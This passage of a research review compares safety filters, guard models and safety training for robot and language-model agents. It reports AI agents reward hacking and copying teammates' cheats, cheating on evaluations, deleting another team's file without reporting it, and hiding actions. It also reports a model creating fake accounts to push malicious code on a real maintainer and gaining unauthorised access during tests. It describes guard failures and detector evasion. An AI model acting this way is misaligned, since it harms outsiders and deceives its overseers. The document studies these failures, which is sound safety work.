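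Level II uses the same tasks as Level I in new environments, so it doesn't test new tasks. The comparison also doesn't include AEGIS combined with SafeVLA or SafeDojo. None of the studies described here tests a filter, a safety-trained policy and the combination of the two on the same unseen tasks.

### Why the published numbers don't settle it

The filter results from one study can't be compared directly with the training results from another because they measure different things. The last column of the table shows how safe each policy was before anyone added a safety method.

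| Study | Base policy | What counts as unsafe | Safety at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | π0.5 | The added obstacle shifts, even by little more than 1 mm | 17% of episodes safe |
| Bolla, LIBERO-10 | π0.5 | An unrelated object shifts by more than 5 mm, or too much force or tilt | 70.5% of episodes safe |
| Nakamura and colleagues, weak policy | Policy trained on 100 demonstrations | Any sweet falls out of the bag | 4 of 15 runs safe |
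| Tayal and Nambi, navigation | Household robot policy | Cost added up over several hazards | Average cost 13.2 |

Even the two studies of π0.5 don't show which design is better, because their test conditions differed. AEGIS faced obstacles placed deliberately in its way, while Bolla's filter had a perfect simulator. The ranking also depends on the measure. AEGIS raised the share of safe episodes by 52 percentage points and Bolla's filter by 23.5, but AEGIS started with far more unsafe episodes. Relative to those starting points, AEGIS reduced unsafe episodes by 62% and Bolla's filter by 80%.

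Safety costs are even harder to convert to other measures. SafeVLA's 83.6% reduction could mean that most episodes became safe, or that just as many episodes had violations but the violations were shorter or milder. In a collision rate, a glass that shifts by 2 mm counts the same as one that smashes on the floor.

SafeLIBERO could support the missing experiment with few changes. Each of its four sets contains four tasks, so researchers could leave one task per set out of all training, including that of the base policy. They could then test the base policy and the safety-trained policy on those four held-out tasks, each with and without the filter. They would have to report unfinished episodes separately, because a robot that never moves in response to a new instruction would get a perfect safety score.

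## Tests and production records of language-model agents

Unlike most robot policies, which have to learn safety from the beginning, a language-model agent usually starts from a chat model that already refuses many harmful requests. Its developers then train it further on tasks such as browsing the web or writing code. This can undo some of the learned safety, even if the training data contains nothing harmful.

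### What task training does to refusals

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained five models on demonstrations of ordinary coding tasks, and separate copies of the three smaller, open models on demonstrations of ordinary web tasks. Before and after training, they gave the models harmful tasks, ranging from illegal file sharing to writing exploitable code. The table gives the shares of these tasks that each model completed and refused (before → after training).

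| Model | Web: completed | Web: refused | Code: completed | Code: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4 9B | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | – | – | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | – | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after the training. On the coding tasks, every model also refused less often, though the change was slight for GPT-4o mini. On the web tasks, only Llama refused less often. Qwen2.5 refused 2 of the 63 harmful web tasks before the training and 8 after it, but the number it completed rose from 9 to 36. Before the training, it rarely refused these tasks but usually failed to complete them. Refusal rates alone would therefore have made Qwen2.5 look safer after the training.

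The exact figures are uncertain. Hahm and colleagues report that the trained Llama web agent completed 62% of harmful tasks and refused 8% in one comparison, but completed 76% and refused 0% in another. Differences of about ten points may therefore mean little, but most of the reported increases in completed harmful tasks are much larger.

### Bringing the refusals back

When the original Llama model refused a harmful web task, its answer always began with "I cannot". After the training, the model was far more likely to begin with the first step of the task. Hahm and colleagues therefore inserted "I can't" at the start of every answer and had the model continue from there. The web agent then refused every harmful task, but its success on harmless web tasks fell from 22% to 10%.

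The PING method searches for a better opening. A language model proposes five openings in each of 20 rounds. The software scores each opening by how often the agent then completes harmless tasks and refuses harmful ones, and the best openings guide the next round. With the chosen openings, refusals of harmful tasks rose by an average of 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on coding tasks, while success on harmless tasks fell by about 2 points.

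PING doesn't change the model's weights, so the ability to refuse must have survived the task training. Hahm and colleagues found signs of it using a simple classifier, trained to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones by the agent's internal activations. In agents that went on to obey a harmful instruction, the classifier's signal was still positive when averaged over the instruction's words, but it was weak at the last position before the answer. Strengthening the signal at that position raised the Llama web agent's refusals from 0% to 96%, though it can also make the agent refuse harmless tasks.

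They also compared PING with two separate guard models, LlamaGuard3 and WildGuard, on coding agents. When they combined PING with a guard model, they counted a task as refused if either one refused it.

| Defence | Harmful refused, Llama | Harmful refused, Gemini | Harmless completed, Llama | Harmless completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | 12.2% | 11.8% | 71.0% | 79.0% |
| WildGuard | 12.2% | 26.9% | 71.8% | 83.9% |
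| PING | 35.6% | 69.5% | 68.6% | 79.0% |
| PING and LlamaGuard3 | 38.8% | 71.8% | 68.6% | 76.6% |
| PING and WildGuard | 39.1% | 80.8% | 68.6% | 79.0% |

PING and WildGuard together refused the largest share of harmful tasks, and the success rate was no lower than with PING alone. If the two had missed tasks independently, the combination would have refused about 43% of harmful tasks for Llama and 78% for Gemini. The measured rates are close to these, so WildGuard caught many tasks that PING missed. Even with both, the Llama agent failed to refuse three in five harmful tasks.

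The comparison favours PING because Hahm and colleagues chose its openings using a few tasks from the benchmarks they tested on, whereas they used the guards as released, and those were built mainly to moderate chat. It remains unclear how well an opening chosen on coding tasks would work for other agents, such as one that handles payments.

### A filter and safety training built from the same examples

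Liu and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison of filters with learned safety. They used the 18,749 examples of the AgentAlign method both to build the memory of their SafeHarbor filter and to train the agents themselves. Then they tested both versions on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless multi-step requests. The last two columns of the table give the agent's scores on the harmless tasks, out of 100.

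| Agent and defence | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Score, all harmless tasks | Score, tasks not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B, none | 0% | 0% | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Mistral-8B, safety training | 82.4% | 2.3% | 55.3 | 56.6 |
| Mistral-8B, LlamaGuard | 96.6% | 22.7% | 52.3 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-8B, SafeHarbor | 86.9% | 21.0% | 53.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 21.6% | 0% | 52.8 | 52.8 |
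| Qwen2.5-7B, safety training | 90.3% | 11.9% | 20.7 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LlamaGuard | 96.0% | 22.7% | 40.8 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SafeHarbor | 89.2% | 9.1% | 49.4 | 53.8 |

With a filter, the agents lost the tasks that it refused by mistake but did the rest about as well as before. Safety training caused fewer false refusals than LlamaGuard but made the agents worse at the tasks they attempted. For Mistral-8B, the two approaches had about equal overall scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, training cut the score by more than half, which Liu and colleagues attribute to excessive alignment. These results come from one training recipe on two small models, so they don't establish that safety training always reduces performance this much.

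The results for GPT-4o are harder to use because the runs with and without LlamaGuard seem to have differed in some other way. LlamaGuard screened requests before they reached the agent, so it could only add refusals, yet GPT-4o refused 50% of the harmless requests without it and 29% with it.

Liu and colleagues also tested SafeHarbor on models with more safety training of their own. The filter improved safety less for GPT-5, which was already safer than Qwen3-32B, but also did less damage to its performance. GPT-5's refusals of harmful requests rose from 69% to 85%, and its false refusals rose from 3% to 6%. Qwen3-32B's refusals of harmful requests rose from 41% to 94%, but its false refusals rose from 1% to 18% and its score on harmless tasks fell from 82 to 66.

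The stored exemptions prevent many false alarms. Without them, SafeHarbor on Qwen2.5-7B refused 25% of the harmless requests instead of 9%, though it also refused 94% of the harmful ones instead of 89%.

### Danger that isn't in the request

An agent can also do harm when nobody has asked for anything harmful, for example by deleting files that someone still needs. Liu and colleagues used Agent-SafetyBench, which has 2,000 test cases in 349 simulated environments, and counted successful defences in cases that require tool use.

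| Defence | Mistral-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Safety training | 30% | 24% |
| LlamaGuard | 36% | 29% |
| SafeHarbor | 39% | 38% |

Here the filters did better than safety training on both models, but each missed more than half of the cases. The same defences had refused between 82% and 97% of AgentHarm's harmful requests, so a high refusal rate on openly harmful requests is poor evidence of how safely an agent does the rest of its work.

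*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) offers part of an explanation. Suppose a user asks an agent to check an invoice and the agent pays it. The payment goes to the right supplier for the right amount, and no single message looks harmful, but the action is unsafe because the user authorised only a review. Jiao and Anderson call this *unsafe tool use*, as opposed to harmful content.

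One test used pairs of transcripts with exactly the same messages and final tool call. The two differed only in the tool's formal description, which lacked some information in the unsafe version. Three guard models did no better than chance at giving the unsafe transcript the higher risk score. On pairs that differed in harmful content, they were right more than 70% of the time.

Yet the guards' internal states contained the missing distinction. A simple linear measure of those states ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly. When Jiao and Anderson made the same change to a tool that the agent had not called, the measure fell to about chance, as it should. The signal was strongest in the network's middle layers and weaker near the end, where a guard produces its verdict. It also had almost nothing in common with the signal for harmful content, so training a guard on one kind of danger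 may do little to help it detect the other.

Hahm and colleagues found a similar result in agents. The agents' activations registered harmful instructions, but the agents still carried them out. In both cases, the networks contained more safety-relevant information than they used.

### Unfamiliar benchmarks

Jiao and Anderson built a guard, TACIT, that uses these internal signals. An ordinary language model processes the transcript of an agent's work, and a small classifier turns that model's internal state into a risk score. TACIT doesn't use the internal state of the agent it monitors, so it can also score agents whose weights are secret.

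They tested TACIT on six benchmarks using the macro-F1 score, which penalises both missed dangers and false alarms. A perfect guard scores 100, and a coin toss scores about 50 if safe and unsafe transcripts are equally common. For the middle column of the table, they trained TACIT on other transcripts from the same six benchmarks. For the last column, they trained it on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each benchmark. They did not retrain the other guards.

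| Guard | Familiar benchmarks | Benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, simplest version | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, best version | 86.2 | 65.7 |

TACIT's large lead mostly disappears on unfamiliar benchmarks. On TraceSafe, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, the best version fell from 86.5 to 48.3, about the same as random guessing. On R-Judge, it fell only from 97.0 to 89.4. Its average is still slightly higher than that of AgentDoG, a guard built for agents and trained on far more data. With a different underlying model, however, the simplest version of TACIT scored 58.3 on unfamiliar benchmarks, below AgentDoG.

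A new benchmark has new tools and tasks, but it also has its own definition of unsafe behavior, so unseen tasks may explain only part of the drop in accuracy. Still, a filter that learned from examples was considerably less accurate on unfamiliar cases, as was the student model in the customer-record experiment.

Detectors also miss more harmful transcripts when the wording is unfamiliar. LlamaGuard detected 90% of a set of harmful transcripts, but only 30% after Liu and colleagues disguised them. GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 99% to 82%.

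### Delay

A guard also takes time to run. In Jiao and Anderson's tests, TACIT needed 40 milliseconds per transcript, AgentDoG 53 and Qwen3Guard 215. Qwen3Guard took longest because it writes out its verdict word by word, while TACIT writes nothing. Liu and colleagues, who measured the whole response, report 307 milliseconds for SafeHarbor, 379 for LlamaGuard and 6.4 seconds for GuardAgent, which writes and runs program code to check each request. The two groups used different set-ups, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

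Most of these delays hardly matter for a chatbot that answers once, but they add up when an agent makes many tool calls. If a guard checks each of 50 calls, it adds 2 seconds to the task at 40 milliseconds per check, and more than five minutes at 6.4 seconds per check. A designer may then decide to leave some of the calls unchecked.

### One budget for a whole task

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that gives the whole task a single risk budget, whereas most guards judge each step separately. At each step, the filter samples several possible results of the next action and scores each for danger, using fixed rules and a language model. It then averages the scores, giving the worst results the most weight, and compares the average with the remaining budget. A risky early step leaves less of the budget for later steps.

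With an agent based on Llama 3 70B, the filter reduced the success rate of attacks in the user's own request from 88% to 44%. For attacks hidden in material that the agent reads while working, the rate fell from 46% to 14%. The best alternative defences lowered these rates only to 71% and 35%. The success rate on ordinary tasks was 58% with the filter and 56% without it.

This risk budget limits a score that rules and a language model assign to actions. Unlike a probabilistic shield's risk budget, it guarantees nothing about the probability of harm. An action with a wrongly low score uses up almost none of the budget.

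### Rules in program code

Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 74% of the stated requirements in three test suites. They also measured the effect of this enforcement by comparing agents with and without it. All the agents had the full list of rules in their instructions, and the enforcement code blocked any tool call that broke an enforceable rule.

| Test | Model | Runs that broke a rule without code checks | Success without code checks | Success with code checks |
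|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline service | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, no run broke an enforceable rule. This result was guaranteed, because Hong and colleagues counted violations with the same code that prevents them and excluded rules that code can't enforce. The results without the checks are more informative. Even GPT-5, which was given the rules, broke at least one of them in at least a fifth of its runs. The medical assistant broke a rule in 62% of runs when a simulated user tried to make it do so.

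Success rose in every row, although many designers expect strict rules to make an agent less useful. The rise is statistically significant for the car and medical assistants. The airline test has only 50 tasks, so its gains could be due to chance. The medical gain depends on the comparison. GPT-5 reached 64% with the benchmark's original tools, which let it write its own database requests, and 67% is not significantly better than that.

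These agents all had a fixed range of work, so the gains may not extend to general-purpose agents.

### After a blocked action

The code checks may have raised the success rate because a blocked call returned an error message with the broken rule and the reason the action was unsafe. In the transcripts, Hong and colleagues saw agents use this feedback to try a safer action and often finish the task. Without the check, an agent might have cancelled the wrong ticket and stopped, believing it had finished the task.

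In the comparisons by Hahm and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, a guard's refusal ended the task, so a single false alarm made the whole task fail. This probably explains part of the difference between the filters that lowered success and the code checks that didn't. The rest may be because the code checks use precise rules. A check that compares two customer numbers, for example, seldom raises a false alarm.

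An agent can also stop and ask the user for approval. One of the car assistant's rules requires it to list the details of certain actions and get the user's explicit consent before acting. Asking lets the task continue after a false alarm, but it protects only users who read the question before they agree.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied teams of agents that could see one another's submissions. *Reward hacking* means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. The experiments covered six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A filter that blocks an action but leaves the attempt visible to other agents may therefore help to spread the idea.

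Bad behaviour can also generalise to unseen tasks without any training. Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record of submissions. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

### Learned safety with the filters off

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, unintentionally tested learned safety during a cybersecurity exercise in which several agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out what they can do. Little but the models' own training kept them from acting against outsiders, apart from the limits of the exercise.

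Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, its model Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two exercises, according to a passage of its report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

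In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in simulation for AISI. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other developers.

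Mythos 5 could thus give the right answer about an action and still take it. When developers test learned safety by asking a model what it would consider harmful, a correct answer may not predict what the model does in the middle of a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues also advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

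Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware that someone was testing them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness is the reason, the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

The test doesn't show how often a released model would do this with its safeguards on. But a filter as simple as blocking internet access would have protected the maintainer, since the agent couldn't then have opened an account on a public website. AISI has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring, and argues that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

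### How much learned behaviour varies

Cheating on tasks is a milder failure that is common enough to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests, counting any action that the rules ban or that falls outside the scope of the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%. When a user challenged them afterwards, the models called the rule-breaking wrong less than half the time, according to CyberScoop. More capable models did not cheat more, and AISI's researchers suspect that the rates depend on how developers train their models.

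The security company Gray Swan found a much wider range among 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

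Cheating rates also differ between models from the same company. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. A customer who switches between models from the same developer may get very different behaviour from the same instructions. A code check that protects files in use would protect them equally well with either model, although an agent that cheats often might get less done with the check in place.

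AISI's exercises and Gray Swan's scenarios differ in difficulty, opportunities for cheating and the models tested, so OpenAI's lower rate in the second test doesn't by itself prove progress since the first.

### From tests to production

Harmful requests are rarer in ordinary use than in benchmarks, so a filter with the same error rates will produce more false alarms for each correct refusal. If 1 in 1,000 requests were harmful, a filter with SafeHarbor's rates for Qwen2.5-7B, which refused 89.2% of harmful requests and 9.1% of harmless ones, would stop about 89 harmful requests and 9,100 harmless ones out of every 100,000. That is roughly 100 false alarms for every correct refusal. The true figure may be much lower, because ordinary requests are probably easier to recognise as harmless than those in a benchmark built to probe the boundary.

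In this example, correct refusals would outnumber false alarms only if the false-alarm rate were below 0.09%. A benchmark with 300 harmless tasks is too small to confirm such a rate. To be 95% confident of meeting the target, a developer would need to run about 3,400 ordinary tasks without a false alarm, and those tasks would have to resemble what customers ask for. None of the guard tests described above measured false alarms on a product's live traffic.

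Missed cases are even harder to count, because somebody has to find them first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an idea of the effort needed to find them. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. As in AISI's test, the usual cyber safeguards were off.

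Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had overlooked. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This record is large, but it mostly covers the company's tests and training runs, not its customers' work. Few of the transcripts showed any sign of internet access, so dividing four by 481 million would not give an accident rate. The result also depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other copies of Claude.

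*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that the evaluator METR compiles from many sources, lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something. These counts don't show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident or how many incidents went unnoticed.
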